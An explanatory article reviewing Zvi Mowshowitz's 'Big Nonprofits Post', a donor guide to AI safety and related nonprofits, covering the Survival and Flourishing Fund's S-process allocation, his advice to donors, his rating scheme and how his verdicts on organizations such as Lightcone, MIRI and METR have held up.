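# Zvi Mowshowitz's "The Big Nonprofits Post": a donor's guide to AI safety organizations

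## What is the Big Nonprofits Post, and how did it come out of the Survival and Flourishing Fund?

"The Big Nonprofits Post" is a guide for donors who want to support work on the risks of artificial intelligence. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote it. He also writes the blog *Don't Worry About the Vase*, which covers AI research, products and policy at great length. He writes full time, funded by anonymous benefactors whose support he describes as generous and essentially unconditional (Mowshowitz, 2024). He published the first edition of the guide in late 2024 and the second in November 2025. On December 1, 2026, he published a shorter giving update instead of a 2026 edition.

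Most of the organizations in the guide try to reduce existential risk from AI, meaning the chance that advanced AI kills everyone or permanently ends human control over the future. Others work on pandemics, nuclear war, or less related causes, such as repealing the Jones Act, an American shipping law.

Mowshowitz gathered much of his material while evaluating applications for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), a grant program funded mostly by Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype. For each round, SFF invites a group of "recommenders" to evaluate the applications, and their valuations influence where part of the money goes. SFF itself only publishes recommendations, and separate entities make the payments.

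### From the 2021 round to the second edition

Mowshowitz first served as a recommender in 2021, in a round that allocated $9.6 million. He saw few great opportunities that year and had enough money for all the good ones he found. He wrote a long account of the round, mainly about the process, partly to persuade more worthy organizations to apply.

By 2024 the main shortage was of money, no longer of applicants. *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round* (Mowshowitz, 2024) reports that the fund received more than twice as many applications as in 2021, that their quality was consistently higher, and that nearly every applicant hoped to spend more than before. Mowshowitz could not fund everything he admired, so he split his write-up into one post on the process and another, the guide, on the organizations. He says in the guide that before that round he had no great places to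 suggest to people who wanted to give money to reduce AI risk.

The 2025 round brought even more strong applications, many from organizations that were outgrowing SFF's ability to support them. Mowshowitz (2025) combined his findings from both rounds in the second edition, *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, and added some organizations that had applied to neither. He also set a higher standard for inclusion because the post was already very long. A companion website, the Big Nonprofits List 2025, lets donors search the entries or sort them by mission, funding needed or confidence.

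An entry opens with labeled lines giving the organization's focus, its leader, how much funding it needs, and how confident Mowshowitz is that it is a good pick, with the last two rated low, medium or high. His verdict follows, running from one sentence to several paragraphs, and then there is usually a link or address for donations. The entry for AI Safety Info lists the focus as YouTube videos about AI safety, the leader as Rob Miles, the funding needed as low and the confidence as high. Mowshowitz calls the videos pretty great, but warns that he is far from the target audience and that donors should check for themselves whether they like the cost per view. He names leaders partly because organizations in this field have confusingly similar names, and a donor who recognizes the person can be sure of having the right one. The person named is sometimes whoever was in charge of fundraising.

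He sorts the entries by type of work and does not rank them within a type. The AI categories cover non-technical research and education, policy and diplomacy, alignment research (getting machine learning systems to do what people intend), and mathematics and decision theory. The second edition adds a category for groups that favor a pause in AI development or a strong international treaty. Other sections cover biological risk, unusual technical projects, donation advisers, organizations that pass donations on to others, and talent funnels, which recruit or train people for the field. His own policy group, Balsa Research, comes first, under the heading "Organizations that are Literally Me".

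The guide contains no negative reviews. Mowshowitz leaves out any organization that he thinks is a poor use of money within its own area, any that would not benefit on balance from his full opinion, and any that asks him to. An organization may be missing because he disapproves of it, because it asked to be left out, or because he never looked at it.

### How the S-process divides the money

SFF calls its allocation method the S-process, short for "simulation process". Each recommender estimates how much good the next dollar would do at each applicant, given how much that applicant has already received. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024), Tallinn similarly estimates the value of deferring to each recommender, and these estimates determine how much money each one directs.

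Since 2024, an applicant has normally needed at least $10,000 in speculation grants to enter the main round, a requirement that did not exist in 2021. These are early, quick grants from a separate group of people, each with their own budget. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF’s Speculation Grants Program* put the size of this group at about 40 in February 2025, including Mowshowitz, with a typical budget of $400,000 each. A recommender can add an application that has no speculation grant, but SFF describes this as rare and says that over 95 percent of the applications evaluated in past rounds had one.

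A speculation grant counts toward the final award, so an organization gets more money only if the round recommends more than it has already received, and then it gets the difference. In 2024, Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the discussion site LessWrong, had $420,000 in speculation grants and a final recommendation of $513,500, so $93,500 remained to be paid. The Effective Institutions Project had already received $210,000 when the round recommended $145,000, and it kept the larger amount. Afterwards, SFF raises or lowers each grantor's budget according to how highly the recommenders valued the grants. In SFF's example, a grantor who starts with $200,000 and makes one well-judged grant of $50,000 ends up with a budget of $249,000.

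Mowshowitz credits this filter with greatly raising the average quality of the applications he read. Part of the improvement he saw since 2021 therefore came about because weak applications were removed before recommenders saw them, and only the rest can reflect a stronger field.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) had twelve recommenders in 2024: six on a main track, three on a fairness track and three, including Mowshowitz, on a freedom track. The two smaller tracks were new that year. SFF's *Application Announcement* (2024) explains that the fund saw fairness and freedom as values that everyone shares but that current politics assigns to the left or the right, so that a mixed panel tends to neglect them. The freedom track sought work on free speech, privacy and other individual liberties, and on self-government for separate territories. All three tracks could evaluate every eligible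 application. Mowshowitz asked how much weight to give freedom and was told to give it some, but not to the exclusion of other factors. He found few applications with a strong freedom argument, moved those up substantially, and otherwise backed the causes he thought best.

Once the valuations are final, the software takes the recommenders in turn. On each turn, a recommender gives $1,000 to the applicant they value most, taking into account what everyone has given so far. The turns continue until the money runs out. Suppose, for example, that recommender A has $3,000, recommender B has $2,000, and they value the next dollar at four applicants as follows.

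| Applicant | A's valuation | B's valuation |
|---|---|---|
| X | 10 for the first $2,000, then 2 | 3 |
| Y | 6 for the first $2,000, then 1 | 9 |
| Z | 4 | 0 |
| W | 3 | 3 |

A goes first and gives $1,000 to X. B gives $1,000 to Y. A then gives X another $1,000, and B gives Y another $1,000, which uses up B's budget. X is now worth only 2 to A, and Y only 1, because B has already paid for the part of Y that A cared about. So A gives its last $1,000 to Z. X and Y end up with $2,000 each, Z with $1,000 and W with nothing.

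Yet W has the higher average valuation, 3 against Z's 2. Both recommenders mildly like W, and one of them sees no value in Z at all, but only Z has a strong supporter with money to spare. Mowshowitz draws the same lesson from the real process, where an applicant mostly needs to find one or more recommenders who value it highly. SFF says it designed the process to work this way and cautions that its recommendations do not represent the group's average opinion.

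The real process partly corrects for this with a simulated recommender whose valuations are the average of all the others. In the example, it would rank W above Z. It directed about 9 percent of the money in 2024, and a few organizations would have received no recommendation without it, including The Future Society, which works on AI governance and was recommended $97,000. The Topos Institute, which does mathematics for AI alignment, got nothing from the averaged recommender; its $213,000 came entirely from the freedom track. Tallinn could also make some final adjustments to the amounts. Mowshowitz's remark that everyone's top priorities always get funded describes the turn-taking but leaves out these adjustments.

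The Survival and Flourishing Fund published its totals for the two rounds behind the guide in its 2024 announcement and its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025).

| Money recommended, in millions | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| By the six main track recommenders | $11.78 | $14.97 |
| By the three freedom track recommenders | $3.29 | $13.99 |
| By the three fairness track recommenders | $2.26 | $1.80 |
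| By the averaged recommender | $1.69 | $3.58 |
| Total recommended | $19.01 | $34.33 |
| Total including excess speculation grants | $19.86 | $34.92 |

Mowshowitz wrote that about $1 million depended on his decisions alone in 2024, which is consistent with the freedom track's $3.29 million split among three recommenders. He served on the same track in 2025, when the average per recommender was about $4.7 million. SFF reports amounts by track, not by person, so his share could be well above or below the average. SFF had expected the freedom recommenders to direct between $2 million and $4 million in 2025, and it notes that recommenders that year gave much less attention to the boundaries between tracks.

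*SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), a breakdown of the 89 organizations recommended that year, put about 86 percent of the funding under AI.

Another change in 2025 was that about $9.7 million of the total took the form of matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only if other people also donate. Applicants who accepted such a pledge got a boost in the S-process calculation. SFF also published *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), a list of recommendations for other donors beyond what Tallinn had funded. The list is based on the recommenders' combined valuations, while Mowshowitz, who was one of them, gives his own judgments and reasons in his guide.

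### How much time each application got

In 2024 Mowshowitz had to evaluate well over 100 applications, several times as many as in 2021, in the same amount of time. The formal commitment included three or four three-hour meetings, with reading and investigation in between. SFF asked recommenders to skim each eligible application and choose which ones to study in depth. Mowshowitz says he spent much more time than he had agreed to, yet he still compares the work to blitz chess. He used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, but it was of limited help.

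For most organizations, he read the application once, looked at a few of the links and documents, and concluded that the organization was very unlikely to reach his bar. He still gave each one a considered valuation, because every recommender's numbers feed into the average. For a smaller group, he also emailed people who might know the work, and in some cases had a phone call. The call generally lasted 30 to 60 minutes, and he could seldom spend longer than that on the organization off the phone. The track system also limited him to sharing notes with the two other freedom recommenders, so the twelve recommenders could not easily divide the reading.

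Under these conditions, he looked for applications that quickly gave him a reason to say "shut up and take my money". There were more of those than he could fund, so a merely promising application had little chance of a second look. He felt most confident when he had a single signal that was very hard to fake, such as someone he trusted working on the project or vouching for it, or a major accomplishment or excellent piece of work that he could verify, often personally. He concedes that this favors insiders and says he tried to correct for it, but probably not enough.

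The method is reasonable for someone with a fixed budget and too many good options. Someone using it will more often miss a good organization that takes an hour to explain than fund a bad one with impressive backers. The guide's verdicts share this bias, and Mowshowitz tells readers to assume that any organization he didn't already know from elsewhere got less attention than it deserved.

### Applicants who followed the 2021 advice

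His 2021 account listed ten things an organization could do to get more money from the S-process. He said these were not the things he wished organizations would do. Two of them were to ask for a lot and to be legible, meaning easy for an outside funder to understand, check and justify.

Asking for more money worked because of how the app represented value at the time. A recommender entered the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and a setting for the shape of the curve between them. By default the curve was a straight line, so if the first dollar was worth v and the last useful dollar was the Nth, the next dollar after x dollars was worth v(1 − x/N). If two applicants had the same first-dollar value, but one could use $100,000 and the other $1 million, then after each had received $50,000, the next dollar would have lost half its value for the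 first applicant and 5 percent for the second, so the second would keep winning turns. Recommenders could bend the curve to compensate, but Mowshowitz says that in 2021 they did not come close to doing so fully.

In 2024, many applicants followed Mowshowitz's own advice, asking for far more than they had ever spent and telling legible stories that tied them to credible people. He does not regret publishing the advice, but he made a separate pass through the applications to undo its effects. He asked whether each request was a reasonable size for the organization, whether it covered all or part of the budget, how long the money was meant to last, and whether the planned growth was faster than is usually wise. He tried to favor modest requests and give no advantage to aggressive ones.

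A change in the app made this easier. Recommenders could now build the value curve from several straight pieces, which let them give an organization's first $100,000 a very high priority and everything after that almost none. In the old version, asking for $500,000 almost automatically made it easier for an organization to get the first $100,000. Mowshowitz guesses that a larger request still helped slightly in 2024, though much less than before, and that it backfired with at least one recommender.

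He also gave extra weight to organizations that other funders would find hard to assess. His main example of the opposite case was METR, which tests the most advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities. Everyone knew it did great work, and its budget was rapidly outgrowing SFF's, so he preferred to save his money for groups with fewer alternatives. The freedom track as a whole recommended $2,000 for METR in 2024, out of a total of $204,000. Mowshowitz nevertheless gives METR a high confidence rating in the guide's second edition and recommends it to donors who want to place a large sum somewhere easy to justify.

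Mowshowitz says the guide's ratings are for donations from outside SFF, so they can differ from the valuations he gave SFF, even where he based both on the same reading. They differ most for regranters, which take donations and pass them on as grants to other organizations. He thought regranters were clearly the wrong choice for SFF's money, but he considers them reasonable for a donor who does not want to do much research, especially one giving a small amount.

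## What advice does the guide give donors, and does it hold up?

Mowshowitz puts general advice on giving before his list of organizations and adds more at the start of the sections on talent funnels and regranters. In much of it, he tells donors to rely less on people like him.

### Your own theory and your own knowledge

Mowshowitz tells readers to listen to arguments and evidence but decide for themselves which causes matter and which strategies are promising. He stresses this most for AI policy, where donors can not only waste money but also fund work they consider harmful. For example, someone who thinks that licensing AI models would entrench a few large companies might, because a guide praised it, give to a group that lobbies for licenses.

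This rule gives little help to the many people who open a guide because they have no worked-out view. It makes more sense for goals than for facts. Donors have to decide for themselves whether they want a pause in AI development, but someone who has seen private evidence may know much better than they do whether a group has changed any legislator's mind. Some entries in the guide separate goals from facts. Mowshowitz says that MATS, which mentors new alignment researchers, is by all accounts very good at its work, and that donors should fund it if and only if that is the work they want to support.

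Mowshowitz thinks the best giving opportunities are those where the donor has local knowledge, such as a colleague whose work the donor has followed for years. His main argument is adverse selection. Other funders have already chosen from the opportunities that are easy to see, so those still seeking money are worse on average. Suppose funders can all see ten projects, five of them good, and they fund four good ones and, by mistake, one bad one. A donor who then picks at random from the remaining five has a 20 percent chance of finding a good one, down from 50 percent among the original ten. If the donor knows of a project that no funder has looked at, its lack of money is not evidence against it.

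Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) describes an early grant that went well. In August 2023, four people gave $143,000 through Manifund, a regranter, to start an AI safety group called Timaeus. One of them was Ryan Kidd, who co-leads MATS and was well placed to spot new researchers. Timaeus later merged with Resolution and received a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, that funder's largest ever in AI safety. However, Manifund picked this case to help raise money, and it is little evidence of how the average early grant turns out.

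Mowshowitz's favorites are hard to reconcile with the adverse selection argument. Lightcone, his top pick, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) are among the best-known organizations in the field, and both still need money. MIRI has warned about AI for decades, and he thinks its staff deserve support in whatever they judge best. It raised only 57 percent of its $6 million goal in its December 2025 fundraiser.

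The adverse selection argument assumes that other funders have enough money for every good project they can see. That was roughly true in Mowshowitz's 2021 round but not in 2024, so the argument is a weaker reason for caution in the shortage he describes than when money is plentiful. Funders also reject organizations for reasons unrelated to quality. According to Mowshowitz's first edition, Open Philanthropy, a large funder, was unwilling to support Lightcone even though Open Philanthropy's own recommenders found Lightcone highly effective. A donor who knows that a rejection was unrelated to quality can safely ignore it.

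Local knowledge has its own bias, since people tend to think well of their friends' work and nobody else may have checked it.

### Looking beyond the next dollar

Donors in this field often compare organizations by marginal value, the good one more dollar would do at each. Mowshowitz warns against relying on this alone, because an organization that has already secured funding for its most important work then looks like a worse choice than one that has put its best work at risk of going unfunded. The first would spend the extra dollar on a less important project.

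Two hypothetical charities, A and B, each have a core program that does 10 units of good per dollar and a side project that does 3. Each program or project costs $100,000, and each charity has $100,000 of its own. A pays for its core program and asks donors to fund its side project. B does the reverse. A donor with $100,000 who considers only what the extra money would fund gives to B.

| What the charities pay for | What the donor pays for | Total good, in units |
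|---|---|---|
| A its core, B its side project | B's core | 2.3 million |
| A its core, B its side project | A's side project | 1.6 million |
| Both their side projects | One core | 1.6 million |
| Both their cores | One side project | 2.3 million |

The donor is right to give to B in the first year, because giving to A would have produced much less. But A has now seen that it secured its core and the donation went to B. If A copies B the next year, both cores need rescuing, the donor can save only one, and the total falls to 1.6 million. The total would have stayed at 2.3 million if both charities had secured their cores.

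A defender of marginal thinking can reply that the donor misjudged the gift's marginal effect. If B would have moved its own money to its core program rather than let it close, the gift paid for B's side project, which is worth no more than A's. A careful donor would ask what B would do without the gift and consider how giving it would affect charities' behavior next year. This is a good reply, but outsiders can seldom tell whether a charity is bluffing or facing an emergency.

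It also gives a small donor little reason to change, because one small gift will not alter any charity's behavior. This is presumably why the heading of Mowshowitz's rule mentions decision theory. Many donors reason in similar ways, so each can ask which policy would work best if all of them followed it.

Mowshowitz is harsher in the second edition than in the first about donors who insist on being the funder of last resort, paying only when a key project or a whole organization would otherwise be in trouble. He calls this defecting, a term from the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by refusing to cooperate but both end up worse off if both refuse. In 2026, Oliver Habryka, who helps lead Lightcone, launched a funding platform that offers a practical remedy. His announcement, *Lightcone Commons*, says the platform will help funders who like the same project share the cost.

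Mowshowitz has not always followed his own rule. In the 2024 SFF round, he held back from large grants to MIRI and METR, leaving them to other funders. If every funder thought this way, an organization they all admired could end up with no funding.

Mowshowitz has a reasonable defense, since he did not require either organization to be in danger and still saw value in small grants as a sign of endorsement. Leaving the large grants to others works as long as other funders make them, and for MIRI one eventually did. After the fundraiser fell $2.6 million short, MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reported a $10 million gift from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Even so, Mowshowitz considered the marginal effect of funding more than his advice to donors suggests. He says he tried to give less weight than other recommenders did to who else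 had agreed or declined to fund an applicant, but that at some point "you care anyway".

### Paying people without conditions, or after the fact

Mowshowitz thinks having to raise money regularly seriously harms the people who do the best work, because they plan around the next application and choose projects that a stranger will understand. He recommends that donors give unconditional grants to individuals who should clearly be left to do what they think best, and make the grants large enough that recipients can stop worrying about reasonable expenses.

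Mowshowitz's main evidence for giving people unconditional support is his own blog, which exists because of such support. He also mentions Gwern, a pseudonymous writer who quickly received support after a podcast revealed that he had been living extremely cheaply, which greatly reduced his productivity. Many readers already admired both writers' work, so these examples don't show how often unconditional money goes to someone who does little with it. With no application or reports, the donor's knowledge of the person is the only safeguard, so the advice suits donors who have that knowledge and favors well-connected recipients.

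Retrospective funding, or paying people for good work already done, avoids part of this problem because the donor can judge results. Mowshowitz also sees it as a way to encourage risk-taking. A project with a small chance of changing the world is hard to fund in advance, and its creators may earn no more if it succeeds than they would from a modest success.

Rewarding finished work encourages new work only if people come to expect such rewards, and one donor can't create that expectation alone. Mowshowitz wrote after the 2024 round that enthusiasm for offering them at the necessary scale had been quite poor.

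One of his strongest candidates is Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and gave up what looked like most of his net worth to keep the right to speak publicly about the company. Kokotajlo now leads the AI Futures Project, which forecasts how AI will develop. Rewarding someone who is still working can also fund what they do next. Donors would find it easier to adopt a more modest version of the rule, giving people with an exceptional record more freedom and not making them prove their cost-effectiveness again every year.

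### Becoming a fundraising target

The second edition adds a warning for people with a lot to give. Once others know that a donor is looking for places to give, any conversation can turn into a pitch, and the donor stops hearing honest opinions. Tallinn created SFF largely so he could truthfully tell people that he did not control the decisions.

In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Mowshowitz (2026) repeats the warning for the AI company employees who are about to become donors. He also worries that the new platform could do the same to him and its other evaluators, though he says this has not happened to him through SFF.

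The danger also limits Mowshowitz's advice to use local knowledge, because a reputation for giving can spoil a donor's relationships with friends and colleagues, the people the donor learns most from. The risk is much smaller for someone giving $500. Giving anonymously, as Mowshowitz's own benefactors do, avoids some of the conflict. He also suggests that donors, especially those who work at AI companies, compare notes with individuals they trust, but he warns against leaving too many decisions to large institutions. Tallinn's solution is open only to the wealthy. Joining an SFF round as a funder takes at least $250,000, and Lightcone Commons accepts people giving $100,000 or more a year.

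### Does the field need more talent?

In 2024 Mowshowitz was generally skeptical of talent funnels. He saw plenty of good people and too few well-funded places for them to work, so he wanted donors to pay for direct work first. He made an exception for leadership and management, which he thought were scarce everywhere. His view depended on the circumstances. In 2021, when money was plentiful, he asked Emergent Ventures India, which makes small grants to talented individuals, to apply for funding and then funded it.

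By 2025 he was still skeptical, but less so. He expected employees of OpenAI and Anthropic to have much more money to give away soon, so people who started training then might find funded jobs when they finished. He also thought the leading AI companies might hire every strong safety candidate they could find. But that demand worried him, because a training program can end up supplying the companies with people who make AI more powerful and do nothing for safety.

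The best argument for funding talent now is that training takes time. If donors wait for the new money to arrive, organizations will spend it competing for the same few people. That money is also closer to arriving than when Mowshowitz wrote the guide. Anthropic's seven co-founders have said they will give away 80 percent of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* (2026). But Mowshowitz believes AI could surpass humans very soon, which would make help that arrives in several years much less valuable. A donor who expects the money to arrive before the most dangerous AI systems should therefore be more willing to fund talent funnels than he is.

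Another reason he gave talent a low priority at SFF was that he expected other recommenders to give it a high one. An outside donor would need to check whether other funders generally do. For donors who do want to fund talent, he prefers programs whose graduates won't need money from the same donors afterwards. Principles of Intelligence, which runs fellowships for alignment researchers, does well on this test because it starts with relatively senior people, most of whom find positions that require no further support.

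### When to let someone else choose

Mowshowitz refused to give SFF money to regranters because he could send it directly to organizations he already admired. Small donors have more reason to use regranters. Mowshowitz advises doing only as much checking as the size of the gift justifies, and ten hours of research by someone who earns $50 an hour costs as much as a $500 gift. Regranters save that time, can make small, well-targeted grants, and keep the donor away from people pitching for money.

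Many small donors already give this way. Longview, which advises large donors, also runs a pooled fund that received $1.5 million from 2,171 people in 2025, an average of about $690 each. Mowshowitz finds Longview's analysis useful but worries that it leans too much toward central, legible organizations. In 2026 he complained more broadly that many regranters are bureaucratic and cautious and make the same mistakes as one another. These faults are tolerable for someone giving $500 but matter far more to someone giving away millions, who can afford to have someone look for the unusual opportunities such funds miss.

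Donors who delegate to a fund still need to check that it is operating. The second edition lists the Long-Term Future Fund, which mostly makes grants to individuals and is now closing. The fund relied on grantmakers who spent most of their time on safety work, and one of its managers explains in *Closing the LTFF* that they often had more valuable things to do than make grants.

### Reading the two ratings

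High confidence means Mowshowitz knows enough to be sure an organization is at least a good pick. Medium and low mean he is less sure and the donor should do more research. Because the rating reflects how much he knows as well as how good the organization is, a low-rated group could be better than a high-rated one. If he last looked at a group in 2024 and has heard nothing since, that alone lowers his confidence somewhat.

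Mowshowitz says a low confidence rating is still high praise, and it often reflects only a lack of time. He included AI Safety Cape Town, a research and community group in South Africa, because one person whose opinion he values endorsed it strongly. But some low ratings reflect real doubts. He says he is "not high on" the Stanford Existential Risk Initiative, a student recruitment program, and recommends it mainly as a better choice than an unrestricted gift to one's old university. Donors have to read each entry to learn why its rating is low. Those who sort the companion website by confidence will mostly see groups Mowshowitz already knew well, and will pass over those where their own knowledge could add the most.

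The guide rates funding needed at three main levels. Low means less than about $250,000 could probably fund the organization fully, medium covers roughly $250,000 to $2 million, and high means the organization could probably make good use of more than $2 million. A few entries are marked "None Right Now". Mowshowitz kept the same thresholds in 2025, although many more organizations had grown into the top level.

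The name of this rating is misleading, because it measures how much money an organization can absorb, not how urgently it needs it. A small group that will close next month without $100,000 gets a low rating, while a large one with years of savings can get a high rating if its plans are ambitious. Mowshowitz's own Balsa Research is an example. According to the fundraising letter in his *Giving Tuesday* (2026), $100,000 a year was roughly enough to keep Balsa open before it expanded. It now needs $250,000 to continue mostly as it is and hire an editor, and could use $650,000 to grow as fast as it thinks realistic. Its rating would be medium, based only on the $650,000 figure.

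Rating organizations by urgency would reward them for letting their best work fall into danger. Mowshowitz suggests that donors contact an organization before giving it a large amount relative to its needs. He also suggests that they not worry much about giving slightly more than it needs, because a surplus frees its staff from fundraising for a while.

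## What does the guide say about particular organizations, and how have its verdicts held up?

Mowshowitz is much more willing to vouch for research groups than for training programs. In the second edition, he gives high confidence to 7 of the 10 groups that do alignment research on machine learning systems, but to only 5 of the 19 training programs, or "talent funnels". Within each category, his confidence depends a lot on whether he knows the people and has seen their work himself.

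### Lightcone, his first choice

In 2024 Mowshowitz called Lightcone's work great and worthy of support, but he praised the AI Futures Project most strongly. A year later, Lightcone was his clear first choice across all categories. Lightcone runs LessWrong, Lighthaven, and the Alignment Forum, where researchers discuss technical work. Its 2024 fundraising post, *the lightcone is nothing without its people*, describes Lighthaven as a campus of about 30,000 square feet in Berkeley for conferences and visiting scholars.

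Mowshowitz argues that losing any one of the three would be a serious and avoidable mistake, and that Lightcone makes many other people's work more effective. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 413* gives some support for the second claim. It reports that Lightcone designed the websites for *AI 2027* (the AI Futures Project's best-known forecast), a book by two of MIRI's leaders, and AI Lab Watch, which tracks the safety records of AI companies. Mowshowitz separately gives high ratings to the groups behind these projects.

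Lightcone costs about $3 million a year to run and earns part of that by renting out the venue. Mowshowitz thinks it could use more than ten times that amount very well. It could pay off its mortgage, buy the surrounding buildings so that neighbors can't cause trouble, and eventually open more sites if it found the right people to run them.

He supports this large claim with little that an outsider could measure. The entry has no figures on readers or events, and no estimate of how much research would have been lost without Lightcone. He relies on his years of using the site and the venue, and he discloses his close ties to the organization. Donors who have also used them can compare his impressions with their own, but others mostly have to trust his.

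### Groups he disagrees with

MIRI's leaders concluded that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. They dissolved their agent foundations team, which did mathematical research on what agents and rational decisions are, and now mainly urge governments to agree to halt AI progress. Mowshowitz calls their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, at least a modest success on its own terms. He disagrees with parts of their approach but rates MIRI highly in both editions, though he says donors should fund it only if they share its view.

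PauseAI campaigns for a pause, including through street protests. In the guide's 2024 entry on the group, Mowshowitz wrote that an outright pause was nowhere near the best policy at that time. He still praised PauseAI's supporters for saying what they believed, though some people thought they should keep quiet to avoid making everyone look foolish. He gave the group medium confidence and told donors who disagreed with it that they had better options.

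The second edition (2025) has no entry for PauseAI, and Mowshowitz does not explain why. Its new category for pause and treaty groups contains only MIRI and the Existential Risk Observatory, which is mostly the work of one man, Otto Barten.

The Observatory's entry is mistakenly labeled medium confidence. The better guide for donors is the text, where Mowshowitz writes that he has lowered his confidence to low because Barten's earlier record is less relevant to the new work. Barten used to focus on publicity, and he got the first article about existential risk into *TIME* magazine. He now studies how a pause could work in practice, for example through treaties and off switches.

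The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank with influence among Republicans, is a harder case because Mowshowitz strongly disagrees with its two main AI analysts, Samuel Hammond and Dean Ball, on important policies. Hammond at first opposed SB 1047, a California bill, vetoed in 2024, that would have set safety rules for the largest AI models. Mowshowitz describes Ball as perhaps the bill's most important opponent, and finds him infuriating at times and the voice of reason at others.

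He still rates FAI highly. Few people who worry about AI can speak to Republicans in their own terms, and he thinks FAI's analysts could not do so if they sided with him on everything. He considers FAI especially strong on compute governance, meaning control over the chips used to train AI, and gives Hammond credit for opposing a moratorium on state AI laws. He advises donors who care only about AI to make sure their money goes to FAI's AI work.

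The argument works only if FAI uses its access well, and on that point Mowshowitz relies partly on private information. He does the same for two other highly rated groups. He says he has confirmed that the Effective Institutions Project helped improve safety practices at a major AI company, but he agreed to keep the details confidential. He also says some of the Center for AI Safety's achievements are not public. These may be his best-informed verdicts, but outsiders cannot check the most important evidence for them.

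The Future of Life Institute (FLI), best known for its 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems, has no entry in either edition. The guide mentions it only in the entry for Talos Network, as one of the organizations where Talos places fellows, and Mowshowitz expresses no opinion of FLI.

### Long shots

Today's leading AI systems are large language models, whose behavior comes from training and is hard to understand by looking inside them. Mowshowitz would be more hopeful if the most powerful AI had a different design that made it easier to get the system to do what people want. Agent foundations research might lead to such a design. He thinks it probably won't progress enough to matter, but he wants donors to support the people working on it because there are so few of them.

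Mowshowitz is confident, for example, that the Topos Institute can turn money into good mathematics. He writes that it "likely amounts to nothing", but he sees a large possible benefit and very little risk of harm. He rates Orthogonal, another agent foundations group, high even though his sources have become less enthusiastic about it. High confidence in these entries means he is sure the attempt is worth funding. He says explicitly that he has high confidence that the Bramble Center, which runs workshops on practical courage, is worth the gamble, but not that it will succeed.

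Mowshowitz is less generous to Focal, a theoretical research group at Carnegie Mellon University that studies how AI agents could cooperate, for instance by showing each other their source code. He rates it low because he thinks sufficiently capable agents would work out how to cooperate without human help, and he worries that nobody would act on the group's findings. He includes Focal's reasonable reply that it also studies the period before AI becomes superintelligent, when early conditions could affect what happens later.

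MIRI's change of strategy left some of this research in need of new funding. Vanessa Kosoy's group, now called CORAL, used to receive money from MIRI but now has to support itself. Mowshowitz rates it high in both editions, though he says he chose not to spend the time needed to study its theories. His verdict therefore depends on his general case for such research and his opinion of the people involved. That case is weaker for donors who expect language models to become dangerous very soon, since a new mathematical approach would have little time to lead to a working system.

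### What changed between the editions

Mowshowitz gave his highest rating, high confidence, to 33 organizations and projects in the first edition, and 29 of them kept it in the second, some under new names. Safer AI, which works on European AI policy, dropped to low confidence. The other three have no entry in the second edition: the Center for AI Policy, a project on AI and psychological manipulation, and Eric Drexler's nanotechnology project.

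The table shows some of the main changes in both ratings.

| Organization | Rating | 2024 | 2025 | What had changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) | Confidence | Medium | High | Mowshowitz had seen more of its leader's work himself |
| AI Standards Lab | Confidence | Medium | High | It had worked on the EU's code of practice for AI |
| Alignment in Complex Systems | Confidence | Medium | High | It had published more good research |
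| Transluce | Confidence | Low | Medium | It had grown to 14 people and had a track record |
| Safer AI | Confidence | High | Low | Its leader had left to start a company |
| Center for Long Term Resilience | Confidence | Medium | Low | He doubted its size, its moderate demands and Britain's influence |
| Convergence Analysis | Confidence | Medium | Low | More groups were studying AI scenarios |
| METR | Funding needed | None | High | It had to raise money again |
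| AI Futures Project | Funding needed | Medium | None | It had secured donations and an SFF grant |

Mowshowitz lowered Safer AI's rating by two levels because its leader, Simeon Campos, left. The earlier rating was largely a judgment of Campos, whom Mowshowitz had known for some time, and he had direct knowledge of some of Campos's behind-the-scenes work. Mowshowitz told donors that someone would need to evaluate the group again before they gave it a substantial amount.

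Other ratings changed for no stated reason. The Safe AI Forum organizes international conferences on AI safety, some with Chinese participants. Its confidence rating fell from medium to low, though Mowshowitz repeated his verdict word for word. The same happened with Talos. The Simon Institute, which works on international AI governance, also fell to low, even though it was shifting its focus to China, which Mowshowitz considers more important than its previous focus. These drops may simply reflect his rule of trusting old information less, but a donor who looked only at the ratings could mistake the drops for bad news about the organizations.

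### What happened to three groups he rated high

The AI Futures Project is the best evidence for Mowshowitz's judgment. In 2024, before the group had published its main work, he considered its SFF application the most obviously worth funding. In April 2025 it released *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI overtakes humans within a few years. By November, according to Mowshowitz, the US Vice President had read it and taken it seriously, and it had done a lot to inform public debate. He picked out an influential project early, but its influence doesn't show that the forecast was accurate or led to better policies.

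The group also no longer needed money. This is weaker evidence that Mowshowitz was right, because some of the funding came from SFF, where he was a recommender.

Mowshowitz's opinion of METR's work held up better than his estimate of its funding needs. In the first edition, in 2024, he wrote that METR needed no money at all because it had just received major funding. A year later it was raising money again. He thought its tests of advanced AI models had become even more valuable in 2025, and that AI companies should be paying for all of them but were not.

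The third group, the Center for AI Policy, lobbied Congress for mandatory AI safety standards. Mowshowitz reviewed its model bill in depth and found it very thoughtful, although he thought its computing power thresholds were so low that the rules would have covered too many systems. He valued having a good bill ready because Congress might pass something in a hurry after a catastrophe. The second edition omits the group without explanation. This doesn't show that the 2024 verdict was wrong, since the draft would still be useful in that situation, but it does show that a highly rated group may not be on his list a year later.

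Other groups he rated highly, including MIRI and Timaeus, have since received large gifts. These gifts show that other funders share his opinion, but some of those funders may have relied on the same people's recommendations. The gifts are also weak evidence of how much good a small donation would have done, especially at an organization that was about to receive a very large one.

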